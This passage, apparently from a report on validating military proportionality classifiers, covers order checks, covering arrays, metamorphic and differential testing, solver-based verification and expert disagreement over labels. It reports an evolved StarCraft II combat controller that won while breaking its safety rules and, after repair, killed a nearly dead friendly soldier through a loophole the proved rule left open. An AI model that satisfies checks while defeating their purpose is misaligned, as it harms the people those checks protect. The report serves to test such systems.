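| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 6 | 2 | disproportionate | proportionate | 2 |

The policy's accuracy is 96.3%, the same as for Maathuis's table with psychological harm. But both of its errors are false clearances, so it approves 2 of the 19 attacks it should stop, or 10.5%. In the state (2, 2, 0, 0), it approves an attack with the highest levels of injury and death for the lowest level of advantage. A commander should be told about this error before the accuracy figure.

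### What the order check finds and what it misses

The order check tests whether more harm or less advantage ever turns a disproportionate verdict into a proportionate one. It uses only the classifier's verdicts, not the rule table. Among the 54 states, 135 pairs differ by one level on one input. A tester needs to compare only these pairs, because any reversal between states further apart must also appear in at least one of the single steps between them.

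The check finds the error at (2, 2, 0, 0). The policy correctly labels (2, 1, 0, 0) disproportionate. That state has fewer deaths but the same injuries, object damage and advantage, so under the policy, adding deaths makes the attack acceptable. The pairs with (1, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0, 1) fail for the same reason. A failed pair does not show which verdict is wrong, but all three failures here involve (2, 2, 0, 0).

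The error at (1, 2, 0, 1) passes. Its milder neighbours, (0, 2, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0, 2), are all in fact proportionate, so another proportionate verdict beside them doesn't look odd.

The check misses any single error on the boundary for the same reason. It catches a false clearance only if the policy labels some milder state disproportionate. A disproportionate state on the boundary has no milder disproportionate state, so wrongly clearing it moves the boundary outwards by one state and leaves the verdicts in order. The check likewise misses a false alarm on a proportionate state if no worse state is proportionate. In the invented rule, 8 of the 19 disproportionate states and 10 of the 35 proportionate ones are in these positions, so a third of all possible single errors would pass.

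The comparisons can also miss many errors at once. A policy that put the limit at 2m + 3 instead of 2m + 2 would wrongly clear 7 of the 19 disproportionate states and still pass all 135 comparisons. Commanders are also most likely to want advice on boundary cases, because few people need software to judge extreme ones.

If the tester has a complete table, the state-by-state comparison finds every error in the policy. The order check is then more useful on the table itself, because there is no second table to compare it with. Maathuis's system dynamics paper describes "higher injury, death, object damage, or military advantage" as pushing the verdict towards disproportionate, but higher military advantage should push it the other way. This may only be a slip in the description, but if the table contained the same mistake, the 36 pairs of states that differ only in advantage would expose it.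 The paper also gives one row as an example, in which low injury, medium deaths, object damage and low advantage make an attack disproportionate. The five states with the same object damage and advantage in which injury, deaths or both are higher must then be disproportionate too, which anyone with the table can check.

### Why the trainer should not write the comparison

Suppose the trainer's code swaps injury and deaths when it looks up states in the invented table. The fitness function uses this code, so the policy evolves to match the swapped table. If the comparison program uses the same code, it reports a match on 54 out of 54 states. But staff enter injury and deaths in the correct order, so eight of the verdicts they could receive are wrong, including four false clearances. The order check also misses the error, because a rule that gives double weight to injuries instead of deaths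 still puts its verdicts in a consistent order.

A second programmer who works from the written table is unlikely to make the same swap. That person should also test the comparison program by flipping each of the 54 bits of a perfect policy in turn and confirming that the program reports only that disagreement, with the right direction.

Published figures would benefit from the same independent recalculation. In Maathuis's cellular automaton paper, the share of proportionate cells in the run with physical harm only falls to 2.2% according to the text but rises to 93.6% according to the results table.

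### When a disagreement counts against the table

The table is the specification, so a disagreement normally counts as an error in the classifier. This is especially clear when a policy evolved only to match the table. The search had no other source of information about proportionality, so the policy's remaining errors are accidents and are not in themselves a reason to change a row.

The table is wrong if it contains two contradictory rows for one state. If two of its rows fail an order check, at least one of them is wrong. The table may also be wrong if legal advisers who judge the case without seeing either verdict reach the same verdict as the policy. If the policy learned from something other than the table, such as advisers' judgements on detailed cases, a disagreement between policy and table is a good reason to recheck the row.

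In aviation, some reference tables have lacked properties expected of them. *Reluplex* (2017) presented a tool for proving properties of neural networks and used it on some of the ACAS Xu networks. Boniol and colleagues tested ten properties from that work on the five original tables, and four failed on at least one table. For each failure, they identified a specific encounter in which the table gives unexpected advice. Some of the failed properties hold for the networks checked in *Reluplex*, so copying a table imperfectly can occasionally remove a flaw. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the expected properties should count as the ground truth.

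In the invented example, the disagreement at (2, 2, 0, 0) clearly counts against the policy. The state (1, 2, 0, 1) is only one point over the limit, and advisers might prefer the policy's answer there. If they do, the people responsible for the table should change the row, issue a new version and have the whole comparison repeated. Until then, the state stays on the list as a false clearance.

### Deploying the table itself

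If a complete table exists, a learned policy can at best match the table's verdict in every state, so it is simpler to deploy the table. Its 54 verdicts fit into seven bytes, and a legal adviser who finds a mistake can correct one row without anyone running a new search and testing the result.

Engineers had a practical reason to replace the ACAS Xu table, which takes up about two gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers. The networks need only 2.4 megabytes. Even this reason is now weaker, because Boniol and colleagues compressed each of their 944-megabyte tables to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes by merging the parts that repeat. The compressed version gives the same advice in every state, but it loses the scores behind the advice, which the system needs when several aircraft are nearby.

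Christensen and colleagues kept the network and added a "safety net", a list of every state the network gets wrong, with the correct answer for each. The program looks in the list first and uses the network only if the state is not there. Their preferred designs got at least 97% of the states right without the list and all of them with it. They trained and tested on the entire table, and explain that the task is to memorise a known function rather than to generalise. For the invented policy, the list would have two entries, and the network and list together would reproduce the rule table. This could quickly repair a classifier that a military has already bought, but it is a strange way to build a new one.

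When no rule covers a case, Maathuis's 54-bit policy still outputs a verdict, with no rule to support it, whereas a table can return "no verdict" and send the case to a lawyer. The order check can safely fill some of the gaps, as it did for the five rows above. Rules can also be incomplete because the inputs leave out things that matter. The concern in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* about lost contextual judgement applies equally to any four-input table and to a policy evolved on the same inputs.

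Noisy inputs don't give the learned policy an advantage either, because it receives the same wrong level as the table would. If analysts can say how unsure they are, the table can use that information. Suppose that an attack has medium injury, no object damage and medium advantage, with a 70% chance of medium deaths and a 30% chance of high deaths. Under the invented rule, the attack is proportionate with medium deaths and disproportionate with high deaths, so the program can report a 30% chance that it is disproportionate. The ACAS Xu networks reproduce scores rather than just the advice partly because, as Jia and Rinard explain, the system uses the scores to cope with uncertain measurements, but a table can store scores too.

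Learning a classifier is easiest to justify when the input space is larger. *Reluplex* notes that a network can sometimes outperform the table it replaces, because the network works with continuous values while the table jumps from one grid point to the next. A proportionality classifier might gain in the same way if it took an estimated number of deaths instead of one of three levels.

Writing the table also takes time. A computer could compare a classifier with a table for ten three-level inputs, which has 59,049 states, in about a second, but experts who spent one minute on each verdict would need 984 hours, or nearly 25 working weeks, to write it. Unless they can express their judgement as a formula, they will label only a fraction of the states. A classifier that generalises well from those labels would add verdicts that the table lacks, but testers would have no expected answers to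 compare them with.

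## Testing when there are too many input combinations to check

At one minute per verdict, an expert would need nearly 25 working weeks to label every combination of ten three-level inputs. With four levels each, the ten inputs give 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations, which would take more than eight years to label. A computer can still run a small program on all of them in about a second. But the tester can't run every case with twenty such inputs, which give about 1.1 trillion combinations, or with an input that may have no fixed levels, such as the estimated number of deaths.

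A string with one bit per input combination is useless at this size. *2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review* (Sloss and Gustafson, 2019) describes how evolutionary algorithms can also produce whole programs and set up neural networks. An evolved rule tree applies a series of tests, such as whether more than 12 deaths are expected, to reach a leaf that holds a verdict. A fuzzy system blends the results of if-then rules that apply by degrees. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums. In all three, one rule or weight affects many verdicts, so a single mistake can cause errors in thousands of input combinations.

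### Covering arrays

Particular values of only some inputs are enough to trigger most software faults. A covering array takes advantage of this with a short list of tests that includes every combination of levels for every set of t inputs. Testers call these t-way combinations, and t-way coverage is the share of the valid ones that a set of tests contains.

Ten inputs with four levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 720 two-way combinations to cover. The inputs also form 120 triples with 64 combinations each, or 7,680 three-way combinations. A short list of tests can cover them all because each test contains 45 two-way and 120 three-way combinations. Covering all pairs takes at least 16 tests, since each test contains only one of a pair's 16 combinations. Covering all triples takes at least 64 for the same reason.

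With ten inputs at four levels each, 16 tests are not quite enough to cover every pair of levels. In a list of 16, each pair of levels from any two inputs would have to appear exactly once. Any given test would then share its level on each input with three other tests, and no other test could match it on more than one input. Since there are only 15 other tests, the list can cover at most 15/3 = 5 inputs.

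Twenty-eight tests are enough to cover all pairs for the ten inputs. The method groups the inputs into five couples and first gives both members of each couple the same level. A standard list of 16 tests that covers all pairs for five inputs then covers all pairs of inputs from different couples. Within each couple, it covers the four combinations in which the levels are equal. Twelve more tests run all five couples through the twelve unequal combinations. A similar construction covers all triples in 112 tests. It starts with a standard 64-test list for five inputs, then adds the 16-test list three times, moving the second member of each couple one level round the cycle the first time, two the second and three the third. Optimisation programs look for still shorter lists, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains an online database of them, as *Covering arrays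 from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) notes.

A set of 112 random tests is less thorough. It has a (63/64)^112, or about 17%, chance of missing any given triple, so it would miss around 1,300 of the 7,680.

Empirical studies support testing only combinations of a few inputs. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of software failures. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) reports a stronger finding from NIST, that combinations of at most four to six inputs can trigger all failures. These figures are a weak guide to testing a proportionality classifier, because it weighs all the inputs against each other.

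Suppose an evolved tree ignores expected deaths whenever the target is a bridge and the strike is at night. The 28 tests include a night strike on a bridge, but if few deaths are expected in that test, the verdict is correct anyway. A night strike on a bridge reveals the fault only when the expected deaths are high, the advantage is modest, and the other harm is too small to make the attack disproportionate by itself. Finding the fault therefore depends on at least five inputs, and covering all five-way combinations takes at least 4^5 = 1,024 tests. If an error occurs in only one combination of all ten levels, the 112-test list has about a 1 in 9,400 chance of including that combination. *Requirements-driven Test Generation* accordingly recommends adding other methods, such as random tests.

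*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies the method to machine learning by dividing continuous values into levels and treating the model's inputs and outputs as the factors. Dividing values this way can hide errors. If "medium" means 5 to 20 deaths and the classifier's threshold is at 18 when it should be at 8, a test with 6 deaths covers "medium" and passes. Testers should therefore use values from both ends of each level. Some combinations are impossible, such as an empty building with high expected deaths, and the test list has to exclude them without losing the valid combinations around them. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) addresses that problem. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) acknowledges criticism of applying the method to deep learning.

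Set-difference coverage, which measures the share of combinations in one data set that are missing from another, may be more useful here than the arrays themselves. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses it to choose which examples to label next. If the attacks planned in a year of exercises contain 3,000 different triples and the training cases lack 450 of them, the difference is 15%. The classifier has no direct examples of those 450, so experts with limited time should first label attacks that contain them.

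Covering arrays only determine which cases to test. Someone still has to supply the correct verdict for each of the 28 or 112 cases, which takes less than two hours at a minute per case.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing does without correct verdicts. The tester changes a case in a way that should have a known effect on the verdict, and checks whether it does. The expected effect is called a metamorphic relation. The proportionality rule supplies at least three:

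- If an attack is disproportionate, the same attack with more expected civilian harm or less military advantage is disproportionate too. On a finite table this is the order check.
- An expected political gain, or an expected fall in civilian morale, does not change the verdict, because neither is a military advantage.
- What happened after the attack does not change the verdict if the information available beforehand was the same.

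The relation about outcomes is worth testing, even though it sounds obvious, because a classifier trained on after-action reports could easily learn to use the number of people who actually died. A tester can swap the outcomes of two reports, leave everything else the same, and check whether either verdict changes. If the classifier has no access to outcomes, the relation holds automatically and doesn't need testing.

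Some plausible relations are wrong. Doubling both the harm and the advantage may change the verdict, because the treaty sets no ratio between them. Two strikes that are each disproportionate can also form a proportionate operation. For example, destroying either of two bridges alone may achieve little, while destroying both cuts off an army. A lawyer should approve each relation before the tester counts a violation of it as an error.

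These tests take little enough computation to run in bulk. With ten inputs of four levels, at most 10 × 3 × 4^9 = 7,864,320 pairs differ by one step on one input, and a computer can compare them all. With continuous inputs, the tester has to choose which pairs to compare, and the best ones are near the boundary between the two verdicts. The tester can find this boundary by taking a proportionate attack and a disproportionate one, trying the attack halfway between them, and repeatedly halving the interval in which the verdict changes. Twenty halvings reduce the interval to about a millionth of its original length. Small steps in every direction from there are far more likely to expose a reversal than small steps from a random attack.

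If a pair of verdicts violates a valid relation, at least one of them is wrong. As with the order check, passing is much weaker evidence, because a classifier whose threshold for deaths was ten times too high could still satisfy all three relations. The method also doesn't provide an error rate, because the share of pairs that fail depends on how the tester generated them.

### Differential testing

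In differential testing, two programs classify the same attacks and people examine the cases where the verdicts differ. This reveals a misplaced threshold if the second program has the threshold somewhere else. For a proportionality classifier, the second program could be a rule set that another lawyer and another programmer write from the treaty and the military manuals, without seeing the classifier or its training labels. It doesn't have to be better than the classifier, as long as it makes different mistakes.

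Independent teams can make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Because some inputs are harder than others, two programs can be wrong on the same inputs more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Suppose each program is wrong on 2% of attacks. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.04%. If instead all the errors fall in the hardest tenth of attacks, where each program is independently wrong 20% of the time, each still has an overall error rate of 2%, but both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4% of attacks, ten times as many. With only two possible verdicts, two programs that are both wrong always agree, so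 comparing them would miss all of these cases, about 4,200 among 1,048,576 combinations.

A shared source is a worse problem than shared difficulty. If both teams start from strike approvals made under a directive stricter than the law, both programs will reproduce the directive rather than the law and agree almost perfectly. Evolving a second classifier from another random seed has the same weakness, because both runs use the same fitness function. Comparing the two classifiers is good at finding errors that arose by chance during the search, but it cannot find a mistake in the fitness function.

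In the same example, the programs disagree on 3.2% of combinations, or about 33,500, too many for lawyers to review one by one. The tester can group them by the rule or leaf that produced each verdict and send the lawyers a few from every group. Some will be attacks on which reasonable commanders differ. These are worth recording as such, because a classifier that returns a firm verdict on them is overconfident even if nobody can call the verdict wrong.

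### Formal verification

Every method so far runs the classifier on particular attacks. Formal verification instead analyzes the classifier's formulas, and can prove that a property holds for every possible input, even when inputs are continuous.

The simplest case is a rule tree in which each question concerns one input. Each leaf then covers a box of attacks, such as those with 0 to 12 expected deaths and at least medium advantage. To check the order relation, a tester compares the mildest attack in each disproportionate box with the worst attack in each proportionate box. If the worst attack is at least as bad as the mildest one on every input, the pair fails, because the tree classifies as proportionate an attack at least as bad as one it classifies as disproportionate. For an input without an order, such as target type, a pair can fail only if the two boxes share a value. If no pair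 of leaves fails, the order relation holds for every pair of attacks. A tree with 40 leaves needs at most 20 × 20 = 400 comparisons, and the result is a proof even if the number of possible attacks is infinite.

For fuzzy systems and neural networks, testers write the classifier as a set of equations, add the opposite of the property they want, and use a constraint solver to search for an input that satisfies all of these conditions. To check the order relation, the solver looks for two attacks where the second has at least as much harm and no more advantage, yet the classifier labels only the first disproportionate. Any such pair is a counterexample with exact numbers. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the property holds for every input. A model checker does the same for systems that act repeatedly, where the property may concern a sequence of steps.

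A solver can finish only if the equations are manageable. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026), about predicting wear in jet engines, lists three properties that make a fuzzy system suitable: a finite list of rules (333 in that model), no memory from one input to the next, and terms with straight-line shapes. The paper contrasts this with an unconstrained neural network of a million parameters. The study did not use a solver, so its model is a candidate for proof but does not have one yet.

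### What solvers found in fuzzy controllers

The closest published precedents come from a small group of engineers who work on unmanned aircraft. In *A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance*, Cook, Arnett and Cohen (2017) checked a hand-designed fuzzy system that steers small drones away from each other. The drones do not communicate, so the main properties they checked required the drones to choose compatible manoeuvres, such as one passing in front and the other behind. Others required the controllers always to turn a drone in the right direction.

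During development, the model checker found a case in which two drones flying head-on, offset by five quadrillionths of a degree, turned into each other, one going left and the other right. The cause was a range of angles that left out one of its end points. Random tests would almost never hit such a case, although two aircraft can meet exactly head-on. The engineers corrected the range, and the final version satisfied every property.

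Two drones still collided in simulation, twice in about 25,000 flight hours with the longer-range separation system switched off. Each time, the drones were flying side by side, almost parallel, and correctly turned away from each other, which took each out of the other's field of view. With no memory of the encounter, both returned to their planned courses and converged again. Every decision satisfied the proved properties, which covered only drones that could see each other. With ACAS Xu, too, correct individual answers did not guarantee safe flight.

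A genetic algorithm trained the controller in Arnett, Ernest and colleagues (2020), *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation*. It is a genetic fuzzy tree, meaning a set of small connected fuzzy systems whose rules and terms all evolve together, and it flies a drone along a corridor while logging targets. Research Outreach's *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), a feature that the researchers approved, lists the four properties they checked:

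- At minimum or maximum speed, the drone never receives a command beyond its capabilities.
- It avoids turning when the distance sensor in front shows too little space for a turn.
- It turns away from a corridor wall less than 50 metres to its side.
- It keeps flying level when it is in the middle of a straight corridor.

The trained controller violated several of the properties it was checked against, and the team left the repairs to future research. The feature does not list the violated properties. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree* later cites this work as having "verified" the system, which here can only mean that the team checked it. When a supplier reports that a classifier "underwent formal verification", readers should ask for the list of properties and the result for each.

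The same engineers carried out repairs in a different setting. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023), in *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, evolved a genetic fuzzy tree to control soldiers, a medical aircraft and a tank in the computer game StarCraft II. It trained on 9,000 simulated engagements and won a battle that the game's own controllers lose. Then the model checker went through four safety rules:

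| Safety rule | Result after training | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The healing bid for a healthy soldier who is not under attack stays below 0.25 | Failed, with a bid of 0.30 | Changed the output of one rule from "low" to "very low" |
| The bid to shoot a nearly dead enemy that another soldier has already targeted stays below 0.25 | Held | None needed |
| The tank holds fire if the blast would hit a weakened friendly unit, unless it would do very high damage to the enemy | Failed, with a firing priority of 0.55 against a limit of 0.50 | Lowered the outputs of the part that rates how safe a shot is |
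| The tank never fires if the blast would hit any friendly unit | Failed on the same case | Retuned several parts by hand |

After the repairs, the model checker proved that the controller satisfied all four rules. The controller had been winning even though it failed three of them, so its fighting record was no evidence of compliance. The repairs were easy to find because fuzzy rules are readable. In the healing case, the counterexample led directly to the one fuzzy rule responsible.

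The two tank rules are a fair stand-in for proportionality because they weigh harm to one group against damage to an enemy. Proving that a rule holds doesn't show that it's a good rule. The strict ban held in its final version, but the tank then lost its test mission, standing idle while the enemy killed every soldier.

In the more lenient tank rule, Ernest and colleagues translated "weakened" into a health level between 0.15 and 0.40, so the rule does not protect a soldier whose health is below 0.15. In the demonstration of the repaired controller, the tank fired on enemies around a nearly dead soldier and killed the soldier too, while complying with the proved rule. An order relation would have exposed this flaw. If the tank must hold fire near a soldier with a health of 0.20, it should also hold fire near one with 0.10 when everything else is the same.

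### Designing for proof

The structure of a model largely determines whether a proof is feasible. Ernest and colleagues split the tank's firing decision into three small fuzzy systems with 25 rules each, 75 in total. A single system with all four inputs would need 5^4 = 625 rules. They also tried using one system for everything, with ten inputs and four outputs. With five levels per input, it would have had 39 million rules, too many for the computer's memory. With four levels, it had 4 × 4^10, or about 4.2 million, and it trained much worse. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest, Carroll and colleagues, 2016) describes the same kind of splitting in an air-combat program with more than 150 inputs.

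Splitting a classifier into small systems means that it can't represent every interaction between its inputs. The 625-rule version ended its training slightly ahead of the 75-rule one. But splitting is particularly useful for proportionality. Suppose one part combines all the civilian harm into a single score, another does the same for advantage, and a third weighs the two scores. If each part preserves order, the whole classifier does too, so the solver only has to deal with three small problems.

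Neural networks are harder to check because a common type of unit outputs either zero or its weighted sum, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 patterns of active and inactive units. *Reluplex* proved properties of ACAS Xu networks by splitting into these cases only when necessary, but the computation required can still grow very rapidly with network size. A developer who only needs the order relation can often avoid the solver by requiring harm inputs to have non-negative weights, advantage inputs to have non-positive weights, and all later weights to be non-negative. A larger harm then can't lower the score for "disproportionate", whatever the training data contained. The restriction may reduce accuracy because the network can no longer learn certain interactions.

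The evolutionary search can also use a solver. Verdier and Mazo (2017), in *Formal Controller Synthesis via Genetic Programming*, combined the two to produce controllers that meet safety specifications. Ernest and colleagues likewise suggest penalising candidates that break a rule. Ordinary test cases lose their value as evidence once the search has used them for scoring, as happened with the 54-state rule table. A proof is still good evidence after such use because it covers all inputs, however the search arrived at the classifier.

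### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the model is small and simple enough for a proof.

| Type of model | Start with | Then add |
|---|---|---|
| Any model with up to a few million discrete states | Order relation on every pair one step apart | Comparison with an independent rule set on every state |
| Evolved rule tree with one input per question | Leaf-by-leaf proof of the order relation | Legal advisers' review of every leaf |
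| Small fuzzy system or fuzzy tree without memory | Solver proof for each part, then for the whole | Independent rule set, to find misplaced thresholds |
| Small neural network | Restricted weights, or a solver proof | Independent rule set, and expert labels for a covering array |
| Large neural network, or one that reads written target files | Metamorphic tests, concentrated near the boundary | Independent rule set, and expert labels for a covering array and for random cases |

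A tester can check a large network on only a sample of inputs, and can't rule out that the verdict reverses somewhere between them. If a rule tree with 40 leaves does nearly as well on the labelled cases, there is a strong reason to prefer it, because a lawyer can read all 40 verdicts in a morning.

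## Whether the rule table itself is right

All comparisons with a rule table so far have treated its verdicts as correct. To check those verdicts, a tester has to find out who wrote them, what evidence the writers used, and whether other competent people would have written the same ones.

### Where the rules come from

*Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting* (Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg, 2020), an earlier paper from the same line of research as Maathuis's 54-state tables, gives some idea of how such rules come about. It describes a fuzzy system for cyber operations that estimates what a cyberattack would do to the target and to bystanders, sorts the effects into military advantage and collateral damage, and then labels the attack. Under one of its rules, an attack is disproportionate if the military advantage is low, the collateral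 damage is high, and both affect only objects.

The researchers interviewed forty commanders from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, took part in two joint military exercises, studied five real cyber operations and reviewed the literature, which gave them much more expertise to draw on than a programmer has alone. But the paper does not trace any rule to a particular interview or incident, so a reader can't tell how many of the forty would endorse a given rule, or what the researchers did when commanders disagreed. The researchers also asked commanders what they needed from an assessment and how they would deal with excessive damage, which is different from asking them to judge cases. One interviewee said that estimating military advantage relies on "the feeling of knowing the opponent", which somebody had to turn into five levels.

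A tester shouldn't assume that the 54-state tables rest on the same interviews. The supplier should provide a short record for each row of who gave the verdict, which cases they had in mind, whether they were applying the law or a stricter national policy, and who disagreed. A row without a record may still be right, but an outsider has little reason to trust it until other advisers have judged the same state without seeing the table's answer.

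### Four experts and two invented attacks

In April 2019, Maathuis and colleagues tested the fuzzy model in a one-day focus group with four military-technical experts. In the first invented case, terrorists are about to fly a drone carrying 3 kg of explosives at a president giving a speech in the middle of a capital city. A coalition can use malware to make the drone fly randomly, so it would probably miss the president but might come down on someone else. Three experts called this cyberattack disproportionate and one called it proportionate. In the second case, a terrorist-controlled ship with chemical weapons on board needs fuel, and the coalition can temporarily disable the civilian pump station that would supply it. All four experts called that proportionate. The model's result matched the majority view in both cases.

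The paper reports an accuracy of 75% on the first case and 100% on the second. The 75% is the share of experts who agreed with the model. The model gave only one verdict per case, so its accuracy on each could only be 0% or 100%. If the majority was right about the drone, the model got both cases right, and if the lone dissenter was right, it got one of the two. Either way, two cases are far too few to estimate an error rate.

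The experts who judged the attacks also supplied the estimates that the model used as inputs. An expert who expects the drone to hit a crowd will probably both estimate high damage and call the attack disproportionate. Some of the agreement between the experts and the model may therefore come from the experts' estimates matching their own verdicts. A better test would take the inputs from one group and the verdicts from another.

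It is also unclear whether the experts were judging only proportionality. When the researchers asked how to reduce the expected harm from the drone attack, the experts suggested taking full control of the drone and landing it somewhere safe, or moving the speech. If either option was feasible, the attack might breach the duty to take precautions even if the harm was not excessive. Some of the three experts who voted "disproportionate" may have meant only that there was a better option.

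### How far experts disagree

A much larger experiment removed that ambiguity by telling participants that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. In *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) report the answers of 289 academic experts on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American laypeople. The participants read about a country defending itself against an invasion. In one scenario the country has a brief chance to bomb the enemy's general headquarters, and in the other it has a brief chance to bomb a fairly small air base, one of the enemy's three. Both targets are next to a densely populated area.

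Participants who accepted the target as legitimate were then asked how many civilian deaths the attack could justify. They could answer that the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, with almost any number of civilian deaths, or up to a number they named. They could also decline to answer.

Because no experiment can measure whether the experts' answers are true, the researchers looked at convergence (whether experts agree), sensitivity (whether they accept more deaths for a more valuable target) and robustness (whether irrelevant details sway them).

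The experts did well on sensitivity. On average, academics and officers accepted significantly more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, while laypeople did not. Experts also chose the two extreme answers less often than laypeople, which suggests that they understood the rule in the abstract. On convergence they did badly:

| Group | Headquarters: median limit (middle half of answers) | Air base: median limit (middle half of answers) |
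|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| Laypeople | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

Even within the middle half of the academics' answers, the highest limit for the headquarters is ten times the lowest. The figures cover only people who named a number (for the headquarters, 66 academics, 99 officers and 196 laypeople). The table leaves out those who declined or chose an extreme answer, so it may understate the disagreement.

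Statman and colleagues treated agreement as reasonable if the range of the middle half of the experts' answers was no greater than the median. When they split the experts by nationality, every group failed this test for both targets. For the headquarters, academics from outside the United States came closest, with a range 1.15 times the median, and American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 times. American experts generally accepted more deaths than the others and agreed less among themselves. Officers' answers did not really differ by combat experience, nor academics' answers by discipline. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the study, concludes that both groups of experts "failed to reach reasonable judgment convergence".

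Suppose a strike on the headquarters is likely to kill 100 civilians. At least half of the academics who named a number set their limit at 125 or higher, so a majority vote among them would label the strike proportionate. At least half of the officers set theirs at 50 or lower, so their vote would label it disproportionate. At least a quarter of each group would disagree with their group's verdict. The verdict in that row of the rule table would depend on whom the developer asked, and a genetic algorithm would reproduce it perfectly either way.

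The experiment probably understates how much experts would agree on an actual table, because naming the highest acceptable number of deaths is harder than judging one strike. Experts whose limits are 50 and 500 still agree about a strike that will kill five people and one that will kill 5,000. The researchers accept that experts converge on extreme cases, but many of the strikes a commander wants advice on fall in between.

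Broad levels can also hide disagreement. Two advisers may agree that "high deaths" is excessive for a medium advantage while one has 30 deaths in mind and the other 500, so they disagree about which attacks the row covers. The table therefore needs a range of numbers for each level, and the advisers must see those ranges before they give a verdict.

An article on the website Just Security also objects that few survey respondents will understand the information commanders use, such as the target's place in the wider operation, the enemy's centre of gravity and the movements of civilians in the area. Experts with a full target file might agree more, so the surveys may overstate the disagreement. But this objection does not support using a four-input table, because each row gives an adviser even less information than the survey scenarios did.

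The evidence on whether presentation affects people's answers is weaker. Some participants read that the attack would kill about 30 civilians before they named their own limit, some read about the attack as a past event, and the order of the two targets varied. The researchers conclude that such details swayed academics and laypeople but not officers. However, none of these effects is significant at the 5% level in their regression, so the experiment does not clearly settle the question. Testers should still shuffle the order of cases and keep suggestive numbers out of the instructions, since both precautions take little effort.

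### Labels from people who know what happened

Advisers who label past strikes may know the outcomes, which the law requires them to ignore. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether people can ignore them. According to the University of Melbourne article *How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019), participants judged three invented attacks. One resembled the 2009 airstrike near Kunduz in Afghanistan, which hit two stolen fuel tankers and killed up to 142 people, most of them civilians. All participants received the same facts about the decision, but some were told that civilians had died and others that none had.

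The outcome influenced all four groups in the study. Australian officers resisted it better than most, and Israeli students with field combat experience resisted it best. Broude and Levy suggest that people with operational experience may be less prone to this bias than legal experts.

A table based on well-known incidents is especially prone to this problem, because incidents usually become well known when they end badly. Advisers who judge mostly notorious strikes may label too many states disproportionate, while advisers who judge successful strikes from a commander's own records may label too few. The obvious remedy is to remove the outcome from the file and change the names and places so that nobody recognises the case. A tester can also repeat the experiment with a few cases, giving half of the advisers a good outcome and half a bad one. If the two groups' verdicts differ much, the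 labels taken from after-action reports need to be redone.

The two experiments support different choices about whom to ask. Combat experience helped people ignore outcomes but did not make officers agree about numbers. It makes sense to recruit both operational officers and lawyers and to record their verdicts separately, so that any difference between the professions is visible.

### Measuring agreement

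The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two advisers give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, particularly if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when the advisers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

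Suppose two advisers, A and B, independently label all 54 states. Both choose "proportionate" for 30 states and "disproportionate" for 14. Of the other ten, only A calls six disproportionate and only B calls four disproportionate. They agree on 44 of 54 states, or 81.5%. A uses "disproportionate" 20 times and B 18 times, so the agreement expected by chance is (20/54 × 18/54) + (34/54 × 36/54) = 54.3%. Kappa is (0.815 − 0.543) / (1 − 0.543) = 0.59.

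Suppose 30 of the states are so clear that no adviser would hesitate over them. Among the other 24, A and B both choose "proportionate" for eight, both choose "disproportionate" for six, and disagree on ten, which are their only disagreements.

| States | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 54 | 81.5% | 54.3% | 0.59 |
| The 24 that are not clear-cut | 58.3% | 50.0% | 0.17 |

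The advisers do only slightly better than chance on the states where a commander might want advice. A tester should therefore decide which states are clear-cut before seeing the labels, and report agreement on the rest separately.

Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two advisers by counting the pairs who agree. The four experts in the 2020 evaluation form six pairs. Three pairs agreed about the drone and all six about the ship, so the average agreement is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 75%. Five of the eight votes were for "proportionate", which gives a chance agreement of (5/8)² + (3/8)² = 53.1% and a kappa of 0.47. If the dissenter had joined the majority on the drone, kappa would have been 1, and if one more expert had joined the dissenter, it would have been 0.11. Because one vote can change kappa that much, a tester can learn almost nothing about the experts from it.

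Disagreement between advisers also limits what a classifier's accuracy can mean. A program that copies adviser A's 54 verdicts scores 100% against A and 81.5% against B. If a supplier reports 98% accuracy in a field where competent advisers agree 80% of the time, the program has probably learned one person's or one committee's opinions.

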